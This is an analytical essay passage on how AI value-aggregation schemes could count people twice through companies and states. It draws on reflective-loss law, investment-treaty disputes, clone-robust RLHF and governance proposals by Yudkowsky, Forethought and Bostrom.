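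The two reasons are easy to confuse. Suppose a wrongdoer takes 100 from a company, and a woman who owns a tenth of it loses 10 in the value of her shares. If both she and the company could recover in full, the wrongdoer would pay 110 for damage of 100. A court could prevent this by deducting her 10 from the company's damages. She would then have 19 in total, her own 10 plus a tenth of the company's 90, and the other shareholders would have 81 between them instead of 90. The wrongdoer would pay only once, but the shareholder would have taken part of what belonged to the company.

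In *Sevilleja v Marex* (2020), the UK Supreme Court had to choose between these reasons. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Sevilleja (Respondent) v Marex Financial Ltd (Appellant)* (2020), Marex had won a judgment for more than $5.5 million, plus costs, against two companies that Sevilleja owned. After the parties saw a draft of that earlier judgment, he allegedly moved more than $9.5 million out of the companies, which soon had only $4,329.48 left. Marex sued him personally. The Court of Appeal held that the rule blocked most of the claim because the companies had lost the same money.

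All seven Supreme Court judges let Marex sue, but they split four to three on the reason. Lord Reed, for the majority, treated the rule as part of company law, based on *Foss v Harbottle* (1843), which generally leaves the company to sue for wrongs done to it. The rule therefore bars shareholders even if the company never recovers its loss, but doesn't bar a creditor such as Marex. Lord Sales, for the minority, thought the rule's main aim was to prevent double recovery. He doubted whether the rule should survive, since a shareholder's loss differs from the company's and courts have other ways to stop a wrongdoer from paying twice.

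Davies thinks Lord Reed was right to protect the company's control over its own claims, because shareholders join on the understanding that they will manage its assets collectively. But he criticises the rule because it stops shareholders from suing and doesn't make the company sue. Marex said the companies' liquidator had done almost nothing to find the missing money. If Marex had been a shareholder, it would have had to rely on him.

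### One channel in a merged system

The company-law reason for the rule is weak in a merger. A shareholder may have agreed to let the company decide whether to sue its directors, but she never agreed to let it decide what a merged system should do for her. And some shareholders, like Ana, didn't choose their shares. So if a person's own weight and her company's weight represent the same claim, the system should keep hers, whereas English law would keep the company's.

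The choice changes the result in the ten-person example. If everybody uses their direct weight, Y wins 6 to 4. If everybody acts through their state, X and Y tie 5 to 5. If the two shareholders act through the company and the others act for themselves, X wins 7 to 6, because the company's weight of 5 replaces the shareholders' combined 2. The system counts nobody twice in any of these cases. In court, the size of the loss limits what a company can claim. A merged system would have to impose its own limit. If it limited a company with two owners to a weight of 2, for example, Y would again win 6 to 4.

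The system would also have to divide each person's aims among the channels that represent them. Ana wants a secure old age, which depends on her fund, her state and her health. Assigning a third of that wish to each channel would be arbitrary, and she might reasonably object to losing her own say over any part of it.

An owner could also exploit the timing by selling her shares just before the system assigned the channels and buying them back afterwards. The English Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Burnford v Automobile Association Developments* (2022), where it applied the rule against reflective loss to former shareholders because they had held shares when the loss occurred.

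### Overlapping claims in investment arbitration

Investment treaties often let foreign investors take a state to arbitration, but they usually have no rule on reflective loss, the loss shareholders suffer when their company is harmed. According to *Part IV*, a commentary by the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment, this has led to duplicate claims and extra costs for states. If a state destroys a factory worth 100, the local company, its parent and the parent's owner might each claim the full 100. Similarly, companies that own parts of one another can record the same asset more than once.

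The American businessman Ronald Lauder and CME, a Dutch company he controlled, brought separate claims against the Czech Republic over the same television station. In September 2001 one tribunal awarded Lauder nothing. Ten days later another ruled for CME, which was eventually awarded about 270 million dollars plus interest. The Czech Republic did not pay twice, but the same investor had two chances to win, and a rule that prevents only double payment would not change that.

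UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has drafted a stricter rule. A shareholder could claim for itself only if its loss was "separate and distinct" from the company's, so it could not claim for a fall in share value or lost dividends. A shareholder that owned or controlled a local company could sue on its behalf only if the state had directly taken all the company's assets, or if the company had sought a remedy locally and suffered something like a denial of justice. Any award in such a suit would go to the company. A further clause, still in square brackets, would extend a claimant's promise not to sue elsewhere to everyone up the chain of ownership who claims the same loss.

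This last clause is the closest legal model for a merger because it combines tracing with a single channel. Governments have not agreed on any of it. CCSI reports that Nigeria warned of endless claims from marginal shareholders, while Switzerland and Singapore argued that the limits would shut out most investors. UNCITRAL's *Remaining provisions on procedural and cross-cutting issues* (2026) still listed shareholder claims among the unfinished provisions in June. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026) describes growing frustration with the pace of the talks.

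### Giving weight only to the residual part

A fourth remedy removes the members' part of a collective's utility function and gives weight only to the rest. In the ten-person example, the utility functions of the states and the company depend only on their members' preferences, so these collectives get no weight and Y wins 6 to 4. If two fifths of the company's utility depended instead on its market share, and X would increase that share, the company would add 2 to X's total, making it a 6 to 6 tie.

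Measuring the residual part requires the utility functions of the organisation and all its members, as well as each member's share in the organisation's aims. Suppose a company with two owners prefers X to Y by 0.8. One owner prefers X by 1 and the other by 0.2. If their shares are equal, the members' part is 0.6 and the residual part is 0.2. If the first owner's share is three quarters, the members' part is 0.8 and the residual part is 0. Both accounts fit the company's decision, and an observer would need many more decisions to tell which is correct.

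Members could also create a residual part by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the states have no weight and the two shareholders claim to be indifferent between X and Y. The company's support for X then seems to come from the company alone, so its full weight of 5 counts. With the support of A's other two citizens, X beats Y by 7 to 6. The shareholders give up 2 points of their own to gain 5 through the company.

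Nobody is well placed to prevent this. The company has the best records but benefits from a large residual part. Its owners know their own wishes but have the same reason to hide them. An outside auditor could look for decisions in which all the members wanted one thing and the organisation did another, but these will be rare in a state with millions of citizens. The merged system might judge better than any auditor, but the parties would have to agree on weights before building it.

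Courts would face a similar difficulty if they tried to reconcile shareholders' claims with the company's by letting shareholders recover only the part of their loss that the company's damages would not repair. Davies thinks judges could hardly ever calculate that part defensibly. They would have to estimate what the shares would have been worth if the company had recovered its assets, and what it would have done with them. American courts already struggle to isolate the effect of a single piece of news on a share price.

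The remedy would still be flawed even with perfect measurement, because giving the residual part any independent weight can make the system choose one option when everybody prefers another.

### Discounting copies

A system might instead detect closely similar inputs and reduce their weight. AI researchers have begun to study such rules for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to build a reward function that scores new answers. Having many nearly identical answers in the training data can distort the scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call these near-duplicates approximate clones in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*.

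The Borda count, an old voting rule, has the same weakness. With three options, it gives 2 points to each voter's first choice and 1 to the second. Suppose someone adds X′, a near-copy of X, to the ten-person example. A's four citizens rank the options X, X′, Y, and B's six rank them Y, X, X′. X gets 8 points from A and 6 from B, so it beats Y 14 to 12. With only X and Y, Y would have won 6 to 4. Procaccia and colleagues show that the standard training algorithm is closely related to the Borda count, and prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change the algorithm's scores.

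Their solution weights each answer by the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, answers are points in a square, and the distance between two points represents how much their content differs. Points at three corners start with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth point added near the third corner takes weight mostly from its neighbour. Those two points then have a combined weight of 0.42, while the first two corners drop only to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that with weights of this kind, adding a close enough copy of an answer has almost no effect on the scores.

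Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of some descriptions changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under theirs. This was one synthetic test, and they say it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

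This work deals with duplicate options, not duplicate voters. The algorithm uses no information about the annotators, so it would not discount one person's answers if they entered the data twice under different names. The problem it does solve is also unlikely to arise in a merged system. Adding X′ to a weighted sum of utilities leaves the totals for X and Y unchanged, provided that the parties' utility scales stay fixed. X would still win by 14 to 11, because the extra weight comes from extra parties.

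The same idea, applied to parties, would treat identical utility functions as copies. All of A's citizens want exactly what their state and the company want, and all of B's citizens agree with theirs, so only two distinct inputs would remain and they would tie. Four people would count as much as six, because people would lose weight whenever they agreed with each other. The rule would also be easy to evade, since an owner with ten companies could give each a slightly different aim. Deleting one of two nearly identical answers loses very little, but two people who want the same thing should both still count. To find duplicate parties, the system has to know whom each party represents.

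Discounting is more useful for the evidence in the first remedy. If ten organisations report what Ana wants and all rely on the same opinion poll, the system shouldn't treat them as ten independent witnesses. When *n* equally reliable reports have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With ten reports and a correlation of 0.5, that is only about 1.8. The discount makes the system less confident about what Ana wants, and her weight stays at 1.

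| Remedy | Data needed | Result in the ten-person example | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count people, with organisations as evidence | What each person wants | Y wins, 6 to 4 | People lose influence if the evidence about them is poor |
| Trace weights to people and rescale | Everyone's share in every collective, and how each collective forms its aims | Y wins, 6 to 4 | Hidden owners, and governments that don't average their citizens' wishes |
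| Allow one channel per claim | Which claims overlap | Y wins 6 to 4 through people; 5–5 tie through states; X wins 7 to 6 if the shareholders use the company | A channel may carry more weight than the people behind it should have |
| Give weight only to the residual part | Utility functions and shares of influence for every organisation and its members | Y wins, 6 to 4 | Members can disguise their own aims as the organisation's |
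| Discount similar options | How similar the options are | X wins, 14 to 11 | Duplicate parties keep their weight |
| Discount similar parties | How similar the parties' aims are | Tie, 1 to 1 | People lose weight by agreeing |

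## How proposals for jointly owned AI would count people

Nobody has had to apply any of these remedies yet, but people have published several designs for an AI that many people or countries would share. The designs differ in what they give people a say over. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) tried to specify what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Two later designs instead divide votes in the organisation that would build the AI: Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

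The side that wins a vote in such an organisation could give everyone on Earth an equal weight in the AI's utility function, or it could give the losing side no weight, so a person's vote is not the same as their weight.

### People as the only inputs

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would model the mind of every living person, extrapolate their preferences, including how people would influence one another, and act where those preferences agree. According to Arbital, everybody has equal weight, and states and companies aren't counted. Yudkowsky wrote that the starting procedure would mention neither political parties nor whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine, and that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

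People's wishes about their country or firm still count as part of what they want. If Ana wants her country to keep its own parliament, her utility function includes that wish. An engineer's wish for her firm to survive is counted once, and the firm's board adds nothing beyond what its directors want as individuals.

The procedure would consider how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. A small nation that strongly opposed the loss of its language might therefore be able to prevent it even if its state had no weight of its own. But this protection is uncertain, because Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay. He worried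 that if the system required compromise from the start, there could never be enough agreement to drop that requirement.

Even if a system counts everyone's wishes once, it can count some people's gains more than once, because people also want others to gain. Suppose each person in the ten-person example cares about her compatriots and adds a tenth of each one's personal gain to her own utility. The gain of a citizen of A then enters the total 1.3 times, once through herself and 0.1 times through each of her three compatriots. The gain of a citizen of B enters 1.5 times, and that of someone nobody else cares about enters once. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this a form of double counting, since people benefit from their own preferences and also from those of their well-wishers. Yudkowsky's procedure doesn't remove it, and removing it would mean ignoring people's real wishes for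 others.

Arbital's reasons for leaving out animals and the dead apply only partly to states. One reason is that wrongly including animals at the start could be permanent, whereas they can be added later if people's extrapolated wishes, meaning what people would want after thinking about it, include giving animals a say. This also applies to states. Another reason is that counting only living people is a simple rule that covers everyone who takes part in politics now. This reason is weaker for states and companies because, unlike animals and the dead, they can protest or withdraw their support if the designers leave them out.

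A comment under the Arbital article makes a similar point about powerful individuals. If equal weights are meant to avoid a fight over the AI, it might be more natural to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people who could most easily obstruct the project.

### A second say for the people who paid

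Arbital also describes a safeguard that would count some people twice. It is meant for a case in which most of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and mistreat them. The AI would proceed in steps:

1. It works out what everyone on Earth would want.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the first result. They can't amend it.
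3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step without those parts of people's wishes that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

A contributor therefore has a say both as one of the world's people and as a sponsor. The sponsor's say is a veto, so it works like a concurrent majority. If the two shareholders in the ten-person example had paid for the AI, they could stop Y but not impose X. Arbital limits this veto by removing strategic motives from the contributors' extrapolated wishes, so that they would reject a result only if it were too horrible to allow, not to get a better deal.

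The article doesn't say how to credit contributions that people make through organisations. If Ana's pension fund helped to finance the AI, the veto might belong partly to her, to the fund's managers or to nobody. The same question would arise for taxpayers if a government programme helped to finance it. To answer it, someone would have to trace the money through the organisations to individual people.

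Yudkowsky's original essay described a smaller check. One person, the "Last Judge", might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could also refuse to run the AI, but were not allowed to steer it.

### Equal entries and unequal influence

Giving each person one entry doesn't guarantee equal influence, because influence also depends on how the AI combines the entries. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, and if they can't agree, the AI follows the wishes of a randomly chosen person. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this rewards people who want to harm others. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the others' expected value without a deal is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which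 is worse than nothing. They would accept almost any terms to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random person's wishes as the fallback.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* finds a comparable flaw in a weighted sum of utilities. An AI might put everyone on a common scale by rescaling each person's utility function so that all have the same variance, a measure of how far the numbers spread around their average. If there are a million options, Bob might give one the highest score and all the others the lowest, while an ordinary person likes half of them. Equal variance then makes the gap between Bob's best and worst options about 1,000 and the ordinary person's gap 2, so Bob outweighs nearly 500 people who oppose him, and with enough options he would outweigh all of humanity.

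This would matter even more if organisations were on the list. Most people would be content with many different futures, but a founder can write a charter that only one precise outcome would satisfy. An organisation with such a charter could have enormous influence even with a nominal weight of 1.

### Votes per head in Forethought's project

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that a group of mostly democratic governments own the project that develops AGI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work and agree to stop large training runs outside the project.

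The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which mainly means not training their own frontier models without permission. Half of this 10 per cent would be divided equally among those countries and half by population. Later members, including companies and individuals, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

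How much this gives each citizen depends on details that Forethought leaves open. The table below uses rounded populations of 340 million for the United States, 5.3 million for New Zealand and 1.45 billion for India. It assumes that all 184 other UN members are in good standing, that their 10 per cent carries votes, and that equity without votes stays in the total. Forethought doesn't divide the 15 per cent among the eight smaller founders, so New Zealand has two rows.

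| Country | Share of votes | Share per million people | Votes per citizen, if an Indian has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 0.153% | about 220 |
| New Zealand, if the eight share equally | 1.9% | 0.354% | about 510 |
| New Zealand, if they share by population | 0.19% | 0.036% | about 52 |
| India, before buying any equity | 1.0% | 0.0007% | 1 |

Even if India bought the whole 23 per cent, an American would still have about nine times as many votes as an Indian. The equal shares for countries would give each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people about 18 times as many votes as an American.

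India might not have even its 1 per cent of the votes. In the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal, influence over decisions is a benefit of membership, so a country that is in good standing but not a member might own equity and receive profits without having a vote. The members would also vote on whether that country was in good standing.

Votes per head are a poor measure of power over ordinary decisions. These need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone with 52 per cent, and New Zealand's votes would never change the result. The smaller founders' votes matter only for major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model and setting limits on its aims. Forethought suggests that these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal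 to any single country or person. The votes would help determine the AI's aims, but a country's weight in those aims wouldn't automatically match its share of the votes.

### When shares without votes leave the total

Those two tests for major decisions are much weaker in the draft treaty than in the main proposal. The treaty doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total used to calculate two thirds. If they do, the United States has 52 per cent and needs almost 15 points more from other countries. If they don't, and companies and individuals buy all 23 per cent, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two thirds.

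The United States would reach exactly two thirds once private buyers held 22 points. It might start above that level, because the project would sell the 23 per cent in stages. Before the first sale, only 77 points of equity would exist, so the United States would again have 67.5 per cent. If the 10 per cent for countries in good standing didn't carry votes either, its share would be 52 of 67, or 77.6 per cent.

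In the main proposal this wouldn't be enough, because six of the nine founders must also agree. But the draft treaty omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could set the limits on the AI's aims and amend the treaty by itself. This is probably a drafting gap, because Forethought describes the American share as 52 per cent of votes and wants real constraints on American power in major decisions. Adding the founders' condition to the treaty would close the gap, however many shares private investors bought.

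The founders' test counts each government equally, whatever its population, and any four founders could block a major decision. The four smallest, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, have about 92 million people, or roughly 1 per cent of humanity. To back up this test, Forethought proposes that, if technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of the founders agreed. This would protect the smaller founders against the United States, but would give no similar check to the billions of people in other countries.

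### Companies as investors without votes

Forethought restricts the project's board to countries to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. It lets companies invest because this would raise more capital and make the plan easier for the private sector to accept. Restricting the board also prevents one form of double counting, though neither reason is about that. If Ana's pension fund owned shares in a company that invested in the project, she could receive some of the profits through the company, but her only votes would come through her state. Companies could still influence the project by lobbying governments or by winning the contract to build the AI.

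Some people might still be counted twice, because the draft treaty invites the European Union to join although Germany and the Netherlands are already founders. Suppose the EU bought 5 per cent of the equity and could vote with it. Each million of its 450 million people would then have about 0.011 per cent of the votes through the EU. If the eight smaller founders shared their 15 per cent equally, each million Germans would already have about 0.022 per cent through Germany, so their total would rise by half. The rule that only countries vote might exclude the EU, but the treaty also describes members as "economic areas", which covers more than countries.

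Forethought justifies the American majority on grounds of feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and the likely alternative to an international project is one that it controls alone. That alternative resembles a disagreement point in bargaining (the outcome if no deal is reached), and it explains what the United States would need in order to sign. The feasibility argument doesn't show that an American's interests matter 220 times as much as an Indian's, and Forethought doesn't claim that they do. Forethought calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

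The arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Forethought borrowed the idea from Intelsat, an international organisation founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat's definitive agreements took effect in 1973, after several years of negotiation. Bostrom notes that the United States dominated Intelsat at first and that other countries gradually gained power. The members of the AGI project would likewise agree definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But voting shares could be much harder to renegotiate once AGI is working than they were for a working satellite network. If the AI had already acted for years on aims that the first voters chose, new shares might come too late to change much.

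### Ana as a shareholder and a citizen

Bostrom would leave AI development to one or more companies, as is mostly the case today. But he would let as many investors as possible buy shares in them, including individuals, governments, pension funds and charities around the world. The host government, which he mostly assumes to be the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

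He suggests there could be several classes of share, all with a right to profits but with different numbers of votes. In his illustration, a class A share has 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. If a company issues 1 billion class A shares, 50 million class B and 1 million class C, there are 2.5 billion votes. The class C shares have 40 per cent of those votes but are only about 0.1 per cent of the stock.

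Ana now buys ten class A shares. Her pension fund holds a million more for its 100,000 members. Her country, which has 10 million people, owns 20 million class B shares through a public investment fund.

| Channel | Shares per person | Votes per person | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own shares | 10 | 10 | Ana |
| Pension fund | 10 | 10 | The fund's managers |
| Public investment fund | 2 | 20 | Officials |
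| Total | 22 | 40 | |

Ana is represented through three channels, but no share is counted twice, because each has one owner and is voted only once. The votes are still distributed very unequally. Her neighbour, the taxi driver without a pension, has only the 20 votes that officials cast. Someone in a country without an investment fund may have none. A founder with 100,000 class C shares has 100 million votes, the same number as 2.5 million people in Ana's position combined, and casts them all personally.

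Ana herself casts only a quarter of the votes in her total. Bostrom points out that three large asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the 500 large American companies of the S&P 500 index. He compares this with representative democracy, in which a few people decide on behalf of many. The comparison makes the asset managers look more accountable than they are, because if Ana's employer chose her pension fund, she may have no practical way to replace the people who vote on her behalf.

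She also has influence as a citizen. Bostrom lists several things that a foreign government could do besides buying shares:

- regulate the company's products at home
- put diplomatic pressure on the host government
- rely on any treaties about AI
- sue in American courts, if the company has a legal duty to benefit the public
- seize data centres on its territory as a last resort

The host government has the stronger power to block a product's development or sale. Bostrom describes the result as a kind of dual veto for the company and the government. An American shareholder is therefore represented through both, a foreign shareholder mainly through the company, and a poor person abroad through neither. As with other concurrent checks, being represented through both lets people stop more things but doesn't give them more votes in the company.

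Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let their members decide how to vote. This would give a say to many people who otherwise have none. It would also favour people who belong to several such organisations, especially if those organisations are rich.

He also considers limiting any one foreign country and its citizens together to perhaps 20 per cent of the shares. To enforce this, someone would have to trace shares held through funds to their owners' nationalities. The limit would apply to shares rather than votes, so in the example above, investors from one country could hold every class C share, and with them 40 per cent of the votes, while owning only a tiny fraction of the stock. Bostrom would reserve the stronger classes for founders, key parties and citizens of countries that accept a framework for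 responsible AI, so the distribution of votes would depend heavily on who qualified.

### Whether open investment is more equal

Bostrom thinks his model would still be more equal than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project, even if every American has an equal stake in it.

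Measuring how much the top 1 per cent of humanity would hold reverses this ranking. If Americans make up 4.2 per cent of humanity and share a project equally, no group as small as 1 per cent of humanity can hold more than about 24 per cent of it. Bostrom reports that the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and he expects share ownership to be even more concentrated. Open investment therefore includes more people but gives the richest 1 per cent a larger stake. Bostrom says that equal influence for all Americans is an optimistic assumption. His estimate for share ownership is also optimistic, because it ignores shares with extra votes.

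The AI's profits would reach more people than votes would, because governments could tax the profits and spend the money on people who own no share of the AI. This spending would not give those people any influence over what the AI does.

Dai, who wrote the early accounts of merging AIs, objected to the windfall for founders and early investors. He thinks many of them have made a catastrophe more likely, and dislikes a plan that would legitimise giving them extra influence over the future. Bostrom replied that society shouldn't retroactively confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, and that moral praise and blame may be a better response. He accepts higher taxes on extreme gains, as long as they stay well below 100 per cent. But founders who paid these taxes on their profits would keep the votes attached to their shares, so the taxes would address the windfall better than the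 extra influence.

Other critics doubt that investors could rely on their property rights. China restricts foreign investment, and even the United States might seize a company that became vital to its security. Bostrom answered that this makes the model less likely but not less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country's promises. Bonds are a weak comparison, however, because a government that defaults finds it harder to borrow again, but one that seized the first superintelligent AI might never need to borrow.

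Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before superintelligence, and it doesn't specify what a superintelligence should aim at. Shareholders would have strong reason to raise that question before superintelligence arrived. If they persuaded the company to turn votes into weights, the AI's utility function would weight Ana by her 40 votes and the founder by 100 million.
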